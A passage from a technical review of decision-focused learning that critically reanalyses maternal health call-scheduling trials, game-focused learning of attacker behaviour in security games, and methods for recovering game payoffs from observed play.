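The 32% reduction is about the same as the 31% from decision-focused learning in the later trial, but the two trials are not directly comparable because the later one called a much larger share of each group. They also used different two-stage models: the earlier trial sorted mothers into 40 clusters with similar behaviour and gave everyone in a cluster the same transition probabilities, while the later one used a neural network to predict each mother's probabilities. The later trial compared decision-focused learning with only one two-stage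 model, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

### Where the predictions improved

After the trial, Verma and colleagues estimated each mother's transition probabilities from her behaviour during the study and used them to judge the predictions. The "top mothers" in the table are those with the highest indices under these estimates.

| | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all mothers | 0.25 | 0.31 |
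| Average error, top mothers | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Negative log-likelihood, all mothers | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Negative log-likelihood, top mothers | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Share of selected mothers who were top mothers | 0.22 | 0.41 |

The decision-focused model was less accurate overall than the two-stage model but slightly more accurate for the mothers who mattered most to the plan. It also tended to divide mothers into two clear groups, one with high indices and one with low, whereas the two-stage model's indices formed a single cluster.

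The theory predicts this pattern, but the estimates used as the truth are unreliable. The study covered only ten weeks, and the workers made an average of 0.6 calls per mother in each treated group. For many mothers, the records therefore contain no evidence of how they would respond to a call, which the index depends on most.

### From listening to health

The planner's reward counts weeks of listening, which is only a proxy for health. A mother can listen for 30 seconds without following the advice, or learn the same thing elsewhere. A model that raises listening most efficiently may select different mothers than a model that prevents the most illness.

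In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) studied whether the calls changed what mothers knew and did. They randomly assigned 34,453 registered mothers to a group in which a decision-focused model chose whom to call or to a control group without these calls. They also ran the model on the control group to identify the mothers it would have chosen. Several months later, interviewers who did not know each mother's group asked her about her health and her baby.

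The model selected 4,495 mothers in each group, but far fewer contributed to the results. After the researchers excluded mothers who had given birth too early for the study and those who did not answer their calls, 701 treated mothers and 850 control mothers completed the survey. The researchers then matched mothers in the two groups who had similar Whittle indices.

The main results come from the first two of three cohorts, which the researchers had grouped by month of registration:

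| Survey result | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Score on the baby's birth weight | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |

Dasgupta and colleagues call all three improvements statistically significant, but the iron result misses the usual 5% threshold. The survey had 23 questions, so about one would be expected to pass that threshold by chance even if the calls had no effect. A standard correction for 23 tests would require a p-value below about 0.002, which none of the three meets. The third cohort showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues attribute this to its higher listening rate, which left less room for improvement. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

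The birth-weight result is also hard to interpret. The question seems to measure whether the baby had a healthy weight, because the scored answer was a weight of 2.5 or more, presumably in kilograms. The paper describes it as a measure of whether mothers knew their baby's weight, but mothers were asked that directly in a separate question, and about 99% of both groups said yes.

The survey also selected mothers differently for the two groups. It included treated mothers only if they had answered the health worker's call, which 77% did, but control mothers received no such call. Mothers who answer calls may be easier to reach or more interested in health advice, and matching on the Whittle index may not remove that difference.

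Even if the improvements are real, they show only that calls were better than no calls. The study had no two-stage group and no group called at random, so it cannot show that decision-focused learning was responsible. It also cannot show that the mothers benefited by listening to more messages, since the conversation with a health worker could have changed their behaviour directly.

### One programme and one team

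ARMMAN put SAHELI, the call-scheduling system, into regular use in April 2022, and by 2024 it had served about 350,000 mothers. Deployment began before the decision-focused trial, so this number does not measure the reach of decision-focused learning alone. *Decisions and Deployment* also describes newer work on restless bandits for maternal care in Uganda, but restless bandit models are not always trained with decision-focused learning.

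Several features of the ARMMAN programme should favour decision-focused learning. A mother's behaviour is surely more complicated than a two-state model allows, there are few records of calls, and the budget makes it important to identify a small group accurately. Some of the same researchers developed the method, ran the trials and reanalysed the results. A trial by another team that directly compared the method with a strong two-stage model would be much better evidence that the advantage extends beyond this programme.

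## How can an attacker model be trained for the defender's benefit?

A defender can plan against a model's predictions, estimate how the real attacker would respond to that plan, and adjust the model to reduce the damage. This is *game-focused learning*, the form of decision-focused learning in which the model describes an opponent. The attacker observes the defence and reacts to it, a difficulty that was absent from the maternal health programme, so records of past attacks cover only his responses to past defences.

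Perrault, Wilder and colleagues developed the method in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) with anti-poaching patrols in mind. Rangers look for and remove the snares that poachers leave. They patrol a small part of the park each day but need a plan for all of it, including sites whose terrain and animal counts differ from anything in the records.

### Patrols as a game

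In a *Stackelberg security game*, the defender commits to a random allocation of guards, and the attacker learns the probabilities and then picks a target. The *coverage* $p_i$ is the probability that a guard is at target $i$. With $K$ guards, the coverages sum to at most $K$.

Let $q_i(p)$ be the probability that the attacker chooses target $i$ when the coverage is $p$, and let $u_d(i) \le 0$ be the defender's payoff if that attack succeeds. Both sides get zero if a guard is there. The *defender expected utility* is then

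$$\text{DEU}(p; q) = \sum_i (1-p_i)\, q_i(p)\, u_d(i).$$

The defender knows her own payoffs $u_d$ and has to learn $q$.

A rational attacker, who values target $i$ at $u_a(i)$, always chooses the target with the highest $(1-p_i)\,u_a(i)$. Real attackers are less consistent, and the *quantal response* model allows for this by making better targets more likely but not certain:

$$q_i(p) \propto \exp\big(\lambda\,(1-p_i)\,u_a(i)\big).$$

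At $\lambda = 0$ the attacker chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows he approaches perfect rationality. Perrault and colleagues mostly use a variant called *subjective utility quantal response*, or SUQR:

$$q_i(p) \propto \exp\big(w\,p_i + \phi(y_i)\big).$$

Here $y_i$ lists the features of target $i$, such as animal density, and $\phi$ turns them into a measure of attractiveness. The negative number $w$ describes how strongly guards deter the attacker. When $w = -4$, raising a target's coverage by ten percentage points cuts its odds of attack relative to any other target by about a third.

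### Three targets and one guard

Perrault and colleagues illustrate the effect of prediction errors with a rational attacker, three targets and one guard. Suppose the defender loses 1 from a successful attack on any target, and an attacker who is indifferent between targets chooses the one best for the defender. The table compares the truth with two wrong estimates of the attacker's values.

| Estimated values | Coverage | Attacker's true expected payoffs | Defender's utility |
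|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 (correct) | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | −0.50 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | −0.50 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.37, 0.37, 0.26 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.15 | −0.63 |

The errors in the last row are half the size of those in the second row, but in the opposite direction. They lead the defender to spend a quarter of her guard's time on a target the attacker doesn't want.

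The comparison depends on how the attacker breaks ties. Under the coverage in the first two rows, all three targets are equally good for him, and the third has no guard. A quantal response attacker would choose each target a third of the time, and the defender's utility would be −0.67. Under the coverage in the last row, the defender's utility against the same attacker would be between −0.63 and −0.67, so the more accurate estimate would lead to a slightly better defence.

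### Which direction of error is worse?

The paper's theorems for two targets are a better guide. The attacker values the targets at $z_0 \ge z_1$, which add up to 1. The defender has one guard, and she overestimates one target's value by $\epsilon$ and underestimates the other's by $\epsilon$. Her best coverage of each target equals its estimated value. A rational attacker then attacks the target she underestimated.

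The table gives the defender's expected loss for true values of 0.8 and 0.2 with an error of 0.1. In the *zero-sum* case, she loses exactly what the attacker gains.

| Estimate | Target attacked | Loss if both targets cost her 1 | Loss if zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 (correct) | either | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | the less valuable | $z_0+\epsilon = 0.90$ | $(z_0+\epsilon)\,z_1 = 0.18$ |
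| 0.7, 0.3 | the more valuable | $z_1+\epsilon = 0.30$ | $(z_1+\epsilon)\,z_0 = 0.24$ |

The two wrong estimates have the same squared error. If both targets matter equally to the defender, one estimate leads to three times the loss of the other, because the attacker goes to a target that is almost unguarded. In the zero-sum case, that same estimate leads to the smaller loss, because the defender loses little from a successful attack on that target.

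Which direction of error is better therefore depends on the defender's payoffs, which a prediction loss does not include. In the equal-cost case, the ratio of the losses is $(z_0+\epsilon)/(z_1+\epsilon)$, so the direction of error matters more when the attacker's values are further apart. A third theorem extends the zero-sum result to quantal response attackers who are close enough to rational.

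### Estimating the response to coverage nobody has tried

To score a new defence, the learner must estimate how the attacker would have responded to it. The off-policy methods described earlier reweight records in which the old and new policies agree. The defender has usually played only one coverage in each training game, so there may be no such records to reweight.

Perrault and colleagues use the structure of the behaviour model instead. The method needs an attacker whose choices are partly random, because a perfectly rational one would attack only his favourite target and reveal nothing about how he ranks the others. The model must also be *decomposable*, meaning that the effect of guards is separate from the attractiveness of the target. In SUQR, if $\tilde{q}_i$ is the share of recorded attacks on target $i$, its attractiveness is

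$$\hat\phi_i = \ln \tilde{q}_i - w\,p_i^{\text{hist}},$$

up to a constant that is the same for every target and cancels out. The learner can then insert any other coverage into the SUQR formula.

Suppose rangers cover three sites with probability 1/3 each, and the sites receive 50%, 30% and 20% of the attacks. With $w = -4$, changing the coverage to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 changes the attack shares to about 17%, 33% and 50%. If each successful attack lowers the rangers' utility by 1, their expected utility per attack falls from −0.67 to −0.75. A learner that kept the attack shares fixed would predict a rise to −0.59.

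This calculation is accurate only if the value of $w$ is correct, and records collected under equal coverage contain no information about $w$. If the true value were −8, the same records would be just as likely, but the third site would receive 74% of the attacks under the new coverage and the utility would be −0.84. Estimating $w$ requires trying different coverages on the same targets. Perrault and colleagues show that the estimate then converges quickly, and they give every method in their simulations the correct value.

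Small samples also cause difficulty. Five attacks on 24 targets leave at least 19 targets with no recorded attack. Taken literally, the formula gives those targets an attractiveness of minus infinity, so a defence scored on that game alone would lose nothing by leaving them unguarded. The learner has to rely on other training games to correct this.

### Differentiating the defender's choice

Training also requires the derivative of the best coverage with respect to the predictions. Implicit differentiation can provide it, but attacks shift when the guards move, so the defender's problem is generally *nonconvex*. It may have several local optima, and its curvature can change sign.

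Perrault and colleagues first run a standard solver to find a local optimum $x$. They then replace the objective near $x$ with a quadratic function that has the same slope and curvature there, keep the original constraints, and differentiate the solution of this simpler problem. They prove that this gives the correct derivative of the local optimum, except in rare degenerate cases, if the objective curves downward in every direction at $x$ (or upward, when minimizing). The derivative describes only how that optimum moves, so it can't show whether a better one exists elsewhere.

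### Simulated attackers

The simulations used games with 8 targets and 3 guards, or 24 targets and 9 guards. Random neural networks determined how attractive each target was and how much the defender valued it. In the standard setting, each target had 100 features, and the learner had 50 training games with five attacks each. The two-stage baseline was a network tuned for small samples, with early stopping and *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training.

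Game-focused learning gave higher defender utility when there were many features, few attacks or, in most cases, few training games. The gap closed as the problem became easier, and two-stage learning did better when targets had few features. The paper's main text describes the advantage of game-focused learning as statistically significant across the range of attacks tested, but the p-values in the appendix contradict this. With 8 targets, the p-value rises from below 0.001 at two attacks per game to 0.22 at 12. With 24 targets, it is 0.89 at 14 attacks.

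### Human attackers

The other data came from an earlier experiment in which people played the attacker. It included 44 games with 8 targets and 44 with 24, each with 30 to 45 recorded attacks. Depending on how many attacks were used for training, game-focused learning did up to 28% better than two-stage learning in the 8-target games and up to 66% better in the 24-target games. Its *cross entropy*, a measure of prediction error, was 2–20% higher.

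The percentages seem to compare improvements over a simple defence that treats all targets as equally attractive to the attacker. They can therefore become very large when two-stage learning barely improves on that defence. The two largest figures are also less certain than the overall pattern. The 28% comes from training on five attacks per game and the 66% from training on one, and neither difference reaches the 5% significance level:

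| Attacks per training game | p-value, 8 targets | p-value, 24 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.0050 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.0040 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.0023 |

The evidence that decision-focused learning does better is therefore good with 24 targets and weak with 8. Two-stage learning did better with 8 targets and only five training games (p = 0.0021), but it still did worse with 24 targets, even when the learner used 30 attacks per game. Perrault and colleagues suggest that the available features cannot fully explain human choices, which may also depend on where a target appears on the screen or on what the player has learned so far.

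The researchers tested the two methods' defences against calculated responses rather than attacks by real people. They estimated each target's attractiveness from the recorded attacks and used SUQR to calculate how people would have responded to the defences. If SUQR describes human attackers badly, the test scores are wrong. The scores may also favour game-focused learning, which trains on the same kind of estimate.

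### Three explanations for the advantage

Perrault and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the improvement. The first was that game-focused learning predicts attacks better, but its higher cross entropy rules this out.

The second was that it handles uncertainty about the attacker better. They expected its advantage to be largest when the two-stage model had high cross entropy, but the advantage was larger when cross entropy was low. This test is confounded, because cross entropy is also low when the attacker strongly prefers a few targets and is easy to predict, and the theorems suggest that errors matter most when his values are unequal. A separate comparison found a larger advantage when values were less uniform, so uncertainty may still play some part.

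The results support the third explanation, that game-focused learning moves its errors to less important targets. Its predictions were more accurate for targets that contributed a lot to the defender's utility and less accurate for the rest, whereas the errors of two-stage learning did not vary with a target's importance. The decision-focused model in the maternal health trial had a similar pattern of errors.

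### Guarantees for two-stage learning

A sufficiently accurate attacker model does lead to a good defence, if the data are suitable. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, study this with *probably approximately correct* (PAC) analysis. It asks how many records a learner needs so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected prediction loss is within $\alpha$ of the best that the model class can achieve. For a general form of SUQR with $T$ targets, the number is of order

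$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + T\log\frac{T}{\alpha}\right).$$

Doubling the number of targets requires slightly more than twice as much data, and halving the error requires slightly more than four times as much.

Sinha and colleagues then bound the utility that the defender gives up by planning with the learned model. If payoffs are at most 1 in size, the loss is at most $2\sqrt{2}\,\Delta$ plus a term proportional to $\epsilon$, where

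$$\Delta = (\alpha + \epsilon^*)^{1/3}.$$

$\epsilon^*$ measures how far the best model in the class is from the attacker's true behaviour, and more data does not reduce it. The cube root makes the guarantee weak. Even if $\alpha + \epsilon^*$ is only 0.001, $\Delta$ is 0.1 and the first term is 0.28.

The number $\epsilon$ comes from a condition on the records, which must include enough coverages within a distance $\epsilon$ of both the truly optimal coverage and the one the defender chooses. Sinha and colleagues give the extreme example of many attacks recorded against a single coverage. A model can predict those attacks very well and still be wrong about every other coverage, including the best one. They argue that this explains why earlier attacker models predicted well but led to poor defences, and recommend collecting attacks against many coverages instead of more attacks against a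 few.

Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016) show in *Three Strategies to Success* that, if the behaviour model has the right form, observing the attacker's responses to three defender strategies is enough to learn his parameters and, from them, a near-optimal defence.

Game-focused learning does not remove the need for varied data, since its estimates of untried coverage depend on $w$.

### If the behaviour model is wrong

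Real poachers may not follow SUQR. Sinha and colleagues tested it on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, with 655 attacks in 2012 across 2,423 grid cells of one square kilometre. A more flexible model, which assumes only that attack probabilities change smoothly with coverage, predicted the number of attacks better. Using all the data, the flexible model's 99th-percentile error across test splits was 2.15, compared with 2.90 for standard SUQR. SUQR did better on a smaller set of attacks by online participants, perhaps because the flexible model needs more data.

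Decision-focused learning can help when a model is too simple, but in this method the simple model is also used to compute the training score. If coverage deters poachers in a way that SUQR doesn't represent, training will improve the defence against poachers who behave differently from the real ones. Missing data cause a similar problem, because rangers cannot find snares where they don't patrol. A low count may mean that a site is unattractive or that nobody looked there.

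The method also assumes that the attacker's response function stays the same. This allows him to react to new patrols as the function predicts, but not to learn new habits or try to influence the training data. A poacher who knew that rangers learned from past snares could set some at a worthless site to draw patrols there. Retraining on recent attacks would help with slow changes in habits, but it would also give such a poacher another chance to mislead the rangers.

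### Smugglers on a network

*Scalable Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Models* (Wang, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to smugglers who travel through a network while the defender places checkpoints on its edges. The number of possible paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so the model predicts the smuggler's route one step at a time instead of treating each path as a target. At each node, the smuggler tends to choose edges that have few checkpoints and lead to attractive nodes. A *graph convolutional network*, which passes information between neighbouring nodes, learns how attractive each node is.

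The quadratic approximation now has one variable for each edge, and computing its curvature matrix takes too long on large networks. Wang and colleagues compute the gradient for only a random subset of edges at each training step, treating the rest of the defence as fixed. This took less time but slightly worsened the defences. Adding a prediction loss made up for the decline by helping training escape poor local optima. The weight on that loss shrinks by 5% after each pass through the data, so it is below 1% of its starting value by the hundredth pass.

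Within 48 hours, the original method could handle networks of up to 40 nodes and the new one up to 80. The new method had lower regret than two-stage learning, and the gap widened with larger networks and noisier features. All the networks and smugglers were synthetic, and the smugglers followed the same kind of step-by-step rule as the one in the model.

### When the opponent moves first

A decision-focused model can fail badly if its training ignores the opponent. *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) studies a smuggler who predicts how long each road will take and picks the fastest route. Before he leaves, the authorities add delays to a few roads. He can see the delays, but the authorities know his prediction model.

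Suppose route B is faster than route A by 4 units of time, but the smuggler's model puts the difference at 2.4. He still chooses B, so his regret is zero and decision-focused training does not correct the model. The authorities then add a delay of 3 to route B. B is still faster by 1, but the model now predicts that A is faster by 0.6, so the smuggler takes the slower route, which he would have avoided with an accurate model.

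As a remedy, the researchers propose training on examples with delays, chosen either at random or as the authorities' best choice under the true costs (worst-case delays). On a five-by-five grid whose costs were too complex for the model, ordinary decision-focused learning had regret about 13 percentage points higher than accuracy-based training once the authorities intervened. Training with random delays gave regret 3 points lower than accuracy-based training, and training with worst-case delays gave regret 6 points lower.

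The results on a map of Anaheim's roads were less consistent. Accuracy-based training beat every decision-focused method, including both versions of the remedy, when the simpler of two cost functions was used. With the more complex one, every decision-focused method did better than accuracy-based training, even without the remedy. Hartmann and Naghizadeh conclude that the remedy restores the advantage of decision-focused learning, but these results, from five simulations per setting, support that conclusion only for some problems.

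### When the defender must predict what is at stake

Perrault and colleagues assume that the defender knows her payoffs and must learn the attacker's behaviour. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that she knows how the attacker behaves and must learn the payoffs. The defender is a ranger who has to predict where the elephants are, while the poachers already know where they are and respond rationally to her patrols.

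They prove that a more accurate prediction can lead to a lower payoff, and say that nothing similar happens with only one agent. But the same thing can happen on the ten-step road, where there is no opponent.

They also find that in some games, a player can do better by planning for a wrong state than for the true one. This has no analogue in a Stackelberg game where the follower breaks ties consistently, because a leader who knows the true state already commits to the strategy with the best outcome. The result must therefore depend on ties or on a different kind of equilibrium, such as one where the players move simultaneously.

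Handina and colleagues tested their methods on two simulated security games. One used GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park, and the other used passenger numbers from 123 Manhattan subway stations. Their best method alternates between training on prediction error and training on the defender's utility, and keeps a new version only if that version does better on held-out data. The table gives averages over five runs.

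| Game | Training | Defender's utility | Mean absolute prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | Accuracy only | −0.831 | 0.110 |
| Elephants | Alternating | −0.173 | 0.458 |
| Subway | Accuracy only | −13.611 | 0.409 |
| Subway | Alternating | −12.578 | 0.736 |

In the elephant game, the defender's loss fell by 79% even though the prediction error was four times as large. The improvement in the subway game was only 8%. Training on utility alone was unreliable in the elephant game, where it averaged −0.404 with a standard deviation of 0.483 between runs. The data on elephants and passengers were real, but the attackers were simulated and perfectly rational, so these experiments do not test whether the defences would work against people.

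## Can the payoffs of a game be learned through an equilibrium solver?

A learner can use an equilibrium solver to recover payoffs from observed play, but often only some of them, because different payoffs can lead to the same play. The method starts from a guess at the payoffs, computes how the players would act, and adjusts the guess until the predicted moves match the recorded ones. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018) developed it for two-player zero-sum games in *What Game Are We Playing?*. They note that an analyst who knows an adversary's payoffs, and not just their habits, can work out how to change the game for a better outcome.

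### Quantal response equilibrium

Suppose the first player chooses action $i$ with probability $u_i$, the second chooses $j$ with probability $v_j$, and the second then pays the first $P_{ij}$. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing strategy. Learning payoffs from this model is awkward because an equilibrium often gives some actions zero probability, so one recorded use of such an action would rule out the payoffs being considered. There may also be several equilibria, and a small change in the payoffs can change the equilibrium abruptly.

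Ling and colleagues therefore use the *quantal response equilibrium*, in which both players choose imperfectly, as the attacker did in the security games:

$$u_i \propto \exp\big((Pv)_i/\tau\big), \qquad v_j \propto \exp\big(-(P^\top u)_j/\tau\big).$$

Each strategy is a response to the other, and the equilibrium is the pair that satisfies both formulas. Here $\tau$ is the temperature. In a zero-sum game, this pair is also the only solution of

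$$\max_u \min_v\; u^\top P v + \tau H(u) - \tau H(v), \qquad H(u) = -\sum_i u_i \ln u_i.$$

The *entropy* $H$ is the same bonus for randomness that softened the choice on the ten-step road. Setting the slopes to zero gives the optimality conditions

$$Pv - \tau(\ln u + 1) = \mu\mathbf{1}, \qquad P^\top u + \tau(\ln v + 1) = \nu\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and the numbers $\mu$ and $\nu$ make each player's probabilities sum to 1. Implicit differentiation then shows how the equilibrium moves when the payoffs change by $dP$:

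$$\begin{bmatrix} -\tau\,\mathrm{diag}(1/u) & P \\ P^\top & \tau\,\mathrm{diag}(1/v) \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} du \\ dv \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} d\mu\,\mathbf{1} - dP\,v \\ d\nu\,\mathbf{1} - dP^\top u \end{bmatrix}.$$

The changes $du$ and $dv$ must each sum to zero. The likelihood of the recorded moves depends on $u$ and $v$, so the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to the payoffs. Solving one linear system of this size gives the gradient for every payoff. Ling and colleagues find the equilibrium by Newton's method, which uses the same matrix.

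### Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes

Ling and colleagues' first test is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the three kinds of win have different values. Suppose rock beating scissors is worth 2, the other two wins are worth 1, and the temperature is 1. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 37.2% of the time, paper 38.9% and scissors 23.9%.

A learner sees these frequencies and knows every stake except the value of rock beating scissors, which she first guesses to be 1. The solver then predicts that each action has a probability of one third. At that point, raising the unknown stake by a small amount changes the probabilities at these rates:

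| Action | Observed share | Predicted share | Change per unit of stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.372 | 0.333 | +0.056 |
| Paper | 0.389 | 0.333 | +0.056 |
| Scissors | 0.239 | 0.333 | −0.111 |

Rock's predicted share rises because rock wins more, and paper's rises because paper beats rock. For each move, we multiply the observed share by the rate of change of the predicted share, then divide by the predicted share. Adding the results gives the gradient of the average log-likelihood, 0.047. The gradient is positive, so the learner raises her guess. The gradient reaches zero when the guess is 2.

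### The loss is still predictive

Ling and colleagues' method passes the training signal through a solver, as game-focused learning does. Its solver computes the behaviour of the people the learner is watching, and the loss measures how badly the solver's output predicts their moves. In game-focused learning, the solver computes the learner's own decision and the loss is her utility.

If the learner later plans with the recovered payoffs, the whole procedure is two-stage learning with a game solver as its predictive model. Unlike a table of observed frequencies, the solver can predict how play will change when the payoffs do. But training does not take into account which errors would harm the learner's plans.

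### Games with turns and hidden cards

In a game such as poker, players move in turn and each sees only part of the situation. A full strategy specifies an action for every possible card after every possible bet. In a one-card poker game with $n$ cards, each player has $2^{2n}$ strategies, or about 67 million for 13 cards.

Ling and colleagues avoid listing them by using the *sequence form*. For each sequence of a player's own moves, it records the probability that he would make them if chance and the opponent's moves made them possible. This takes only $4n$ numbers, or 52 for 13 cards. The numbers for the moves available at a decision must add up to the number for the player's earlier moves leading there, which is a flow constraint like those on visit counts in an MDP.

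The entropy bonus also changes. Each decision gets its own bonus, weighted by the probability of the player's earlier moves:

$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_i} u_a \ln\frac{u_a}{u_{p_i}}.$$

Here $i$ is an *information set*, a group of situations that the player cannot tell apart. The set $\mathcal{A}_i$ contains the moves available there, and $p_i$ is the player's previous move. Ling and colleagues prove that the result is equivalent to the quantal response equilibrium over full strategies at a temperature of 1. The gradient then follows as before.

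They ran three tests:

- **Rock-paper-scissors.** The stakes depended on two observable features, and the learner had to find the weights. Predictions improved greatly with more data. With only 200 observations, the learned weights could drift away from the true ones.
- **One-card poker.** The deck had four cards and an uneven mix, which the learner inferred from the betting. There were three decks, with five training sets for each.
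- **Security.** A defender divided five analysts between two targets, and each analyst independently stopped an attack with probability one half. The learner inferred the value of both targets from the defender's allocations alone. There were three pairs of values with ten runs each, both for a single attack and for two attacks in a row.

The paper plots the errors but does not give their values. They generally fell as the data grew. The two exceptions were one of the two-attack security games and rock-paper-scissors between 2,000 and 5,000 observations, where more data improved the predicted strategies but did not bring the learned payoffs closer to the true ones.

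All the players in these tests were simulated and followed exactly the equilibrium that the model assumed. The tests therefore show that the method can recover payoffs when its assumption about behaviour is correct, but not that it can recover the payoffs of real poker players or attackers.

### Learning how rational the players are

A single fixed temperature is a strong assumption, because people may play some stages of a game more carefully than others. In a second paper, *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019) gave each information set its own temperature and learned the temperatures from play. Separate temperatures allow behaviour that no adjustment of the payoffs could produce. For example, a strong player and a weak one play a symmetric game differently, but symmetric payoffs and equal temperatures always lead to identical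 strategies.

The model can also group similar actions. Suppose a traveller likes a car, a red bus and a blue bus equally. The standard quantal response gives each a probability of one third, although the colour of the bus should not matter. Grouping the buses can raise the car's probability to one half.

The 2019 paper also replaces Newton's method, which is slow and uses a lot of memory on large game trees. The new solver alternates between the two players, improving each one's strategy in a single pass through the tree. A similar algorithm computes the gradient, because that calculation has the same max-min structure. In one random game, where the payoff matrix had more than 1.4 million rows and columns, solving the linear system directly took over 10 gigabytes of memory. The new method finished in less than a minute with no noticeable increase in memory.

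In a poker experiment with 2,000 training observations and 1,000 test observations, Ling and colleagues learned four weights that determined the players' temperatures. Both solvers came close to the best possible loss after about 30 passes through the data, but Newton's method took almost 100 times as long as the other solver.

The paper's only human data come from a one-player game. Four cards lie face down in two rows, and the player must guess which row has the higher total. She can spend points to reveal cards before guessing. A correct guess earns 60 points and a wrong one loses 50. The table shows the prediction loss (lower is better).

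| Model | Whole game | Final guess only |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 1.833 | 0.693 |
| One temperature per stage | 1.422 | 0.130 |
| Temperatures that depend on age and education | 1.419 | 0.145 |

Learning the temperatures clearly helped. They were lower, meaning more rational play, among better-educated people and those in their mid-twenties and thirties. But using age and education improved the overall loss by only 0.003 and made predictions of the final guess worse. The game has no opponent, so these data can't test whether people play the equilibrium of a two-player game.

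### Payoffs that play cannot reveal

Adding the same amount to every payoff in $P$ never changes play, so no amount of data can reveal that amount. The ambiguity usually goes much further. If the first player has $m$ actions and the second has $n$, the equilibrium gives only $m+n-2$ equations for $mn$ payoffs. For the first player, they are

$$\sum_j (P_{ij} - P_{1j})\,v_j = \tau \ln\frac{u_i}{u_1}, \qquad i = 2,\dots,m,$$

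and the second player's are similar. A game with ten actions each has 100 payoffs and 18 equations.

The usual solution is to describe the payoffs with fewer parameters. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. They prove that play determines the weights if and only if the equations contain $d$ independent constraints, a requirement they call the rank condition.

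Having at least $d$ equations is not enough. Rock-paper-scissors has four equations and only three unknown stakes, but the game is symmetric, so the second player's two equations repeat the first player's. Two different sets of stakes can then produce the same play. For example, if all three stakes are 1 or all three are 5, both players choose each action a third of the time. These two games respond differently to a change:

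| Original stakes | Original play | Rock's share after the rock–scissors stake rises by 1 | Paper's share | Scissors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | one third each | 0.372 | 0.389 | 0.239 |
| All 5 | one third each | 0.325 | 0.371 | 0.304 |

Rock becomes more common in the first game and less common in the second. Either set of stakes is enough to predict the original game, but a learner who plans to change the prizes needs to know which set is right, and records of the original game contain no evidence about that. Ling and colleagues' version of the game avoids this problem because its stakes vary with observable features, and each new combination of features adds equations for the same weights.

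Liao and colleagues' experiments show that a learned model can predict play accurately without recovering the true payoffs. In a game that met the rank condition, the errors in the payoffs and in the predicted play both shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the number of samples $N$ grew from 1,000 to a million. In a game that did not meet the condition, the predicted play still converged to the true play, but the estimated payoffs did not converge to the true payoffs.

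They also studied *Markov games*, in which the players' moves determine the next state as well as the current reward. Play reveals information about the long-run value of each pair of moves, so the learner must subtract the expected value of the next state to obtain the reward. This requires a transition model, which they estimate from the same records. Their simulated game had four states, six steps and five actions per player, and they repeated it 100 times:

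| Samples | Error in rewards | Error in predicted play |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

The reward error of Liao and colleagues' method is levelling off, although they describe the method as statistically consistent. Doubling the data from 50,000 to 100,000 reduced the error by 8%, whereas an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ would have fallen by 29%. Their theorem is about recovering the whole set of rewards that fit the observed play, so it does not guarantee that one reward function picked from that set will approach the true one.

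### Stakes or temperature?

All these equations assume a known temperature. Doubling both the payoffs and the temperature leaves play unchanged, so if the temperature is unknown, careless players with a lot at stake look the same as careful players with little at stake. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) resolves this by assuming that the vector of payoff weights has a known length, which it sets to 1. It estimates the ratio of the weights to the temperature by least squares, then chooses the temperature that gives the weights that length.

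They tested this on simulated games with ten actions per player, five features, 10,000 samples and a true temperature of 2:

| What the learner assumes | Error in the payoff weights |
|---|---|
| Length of the weights is 1 | 0.124 |
| Temperature is 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Temperature is 1 | 0.503 |
| Temperature is 4 | 1.045 |

The large errors in these results are almost entirely errors of scale, though Virk and colleagues present the results as evidence that their method is necessary when the temperature is unknown. Assuming a temperature of 1 halves every estimated weight, which alone produces an error of 0.5 because the true weight vector has length 1. Their method avoids this error because it is given the correct length instead of the correct temperature, but an analyst studying real players would seldom know either. Virk and colleagues note that a wrong length still leaves the relative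 sizes of the weights correct.

The relative sizes of the payoffs and the temperature are enough to predict play in the same game. Predicting the effect of a fixed fine also requires their absolute sizes, because the effect depends on how large the fine is compared with them. A similar ambiguity arises when a learner infers a person's reward function from behaviour.

### From road users' costs to tolls

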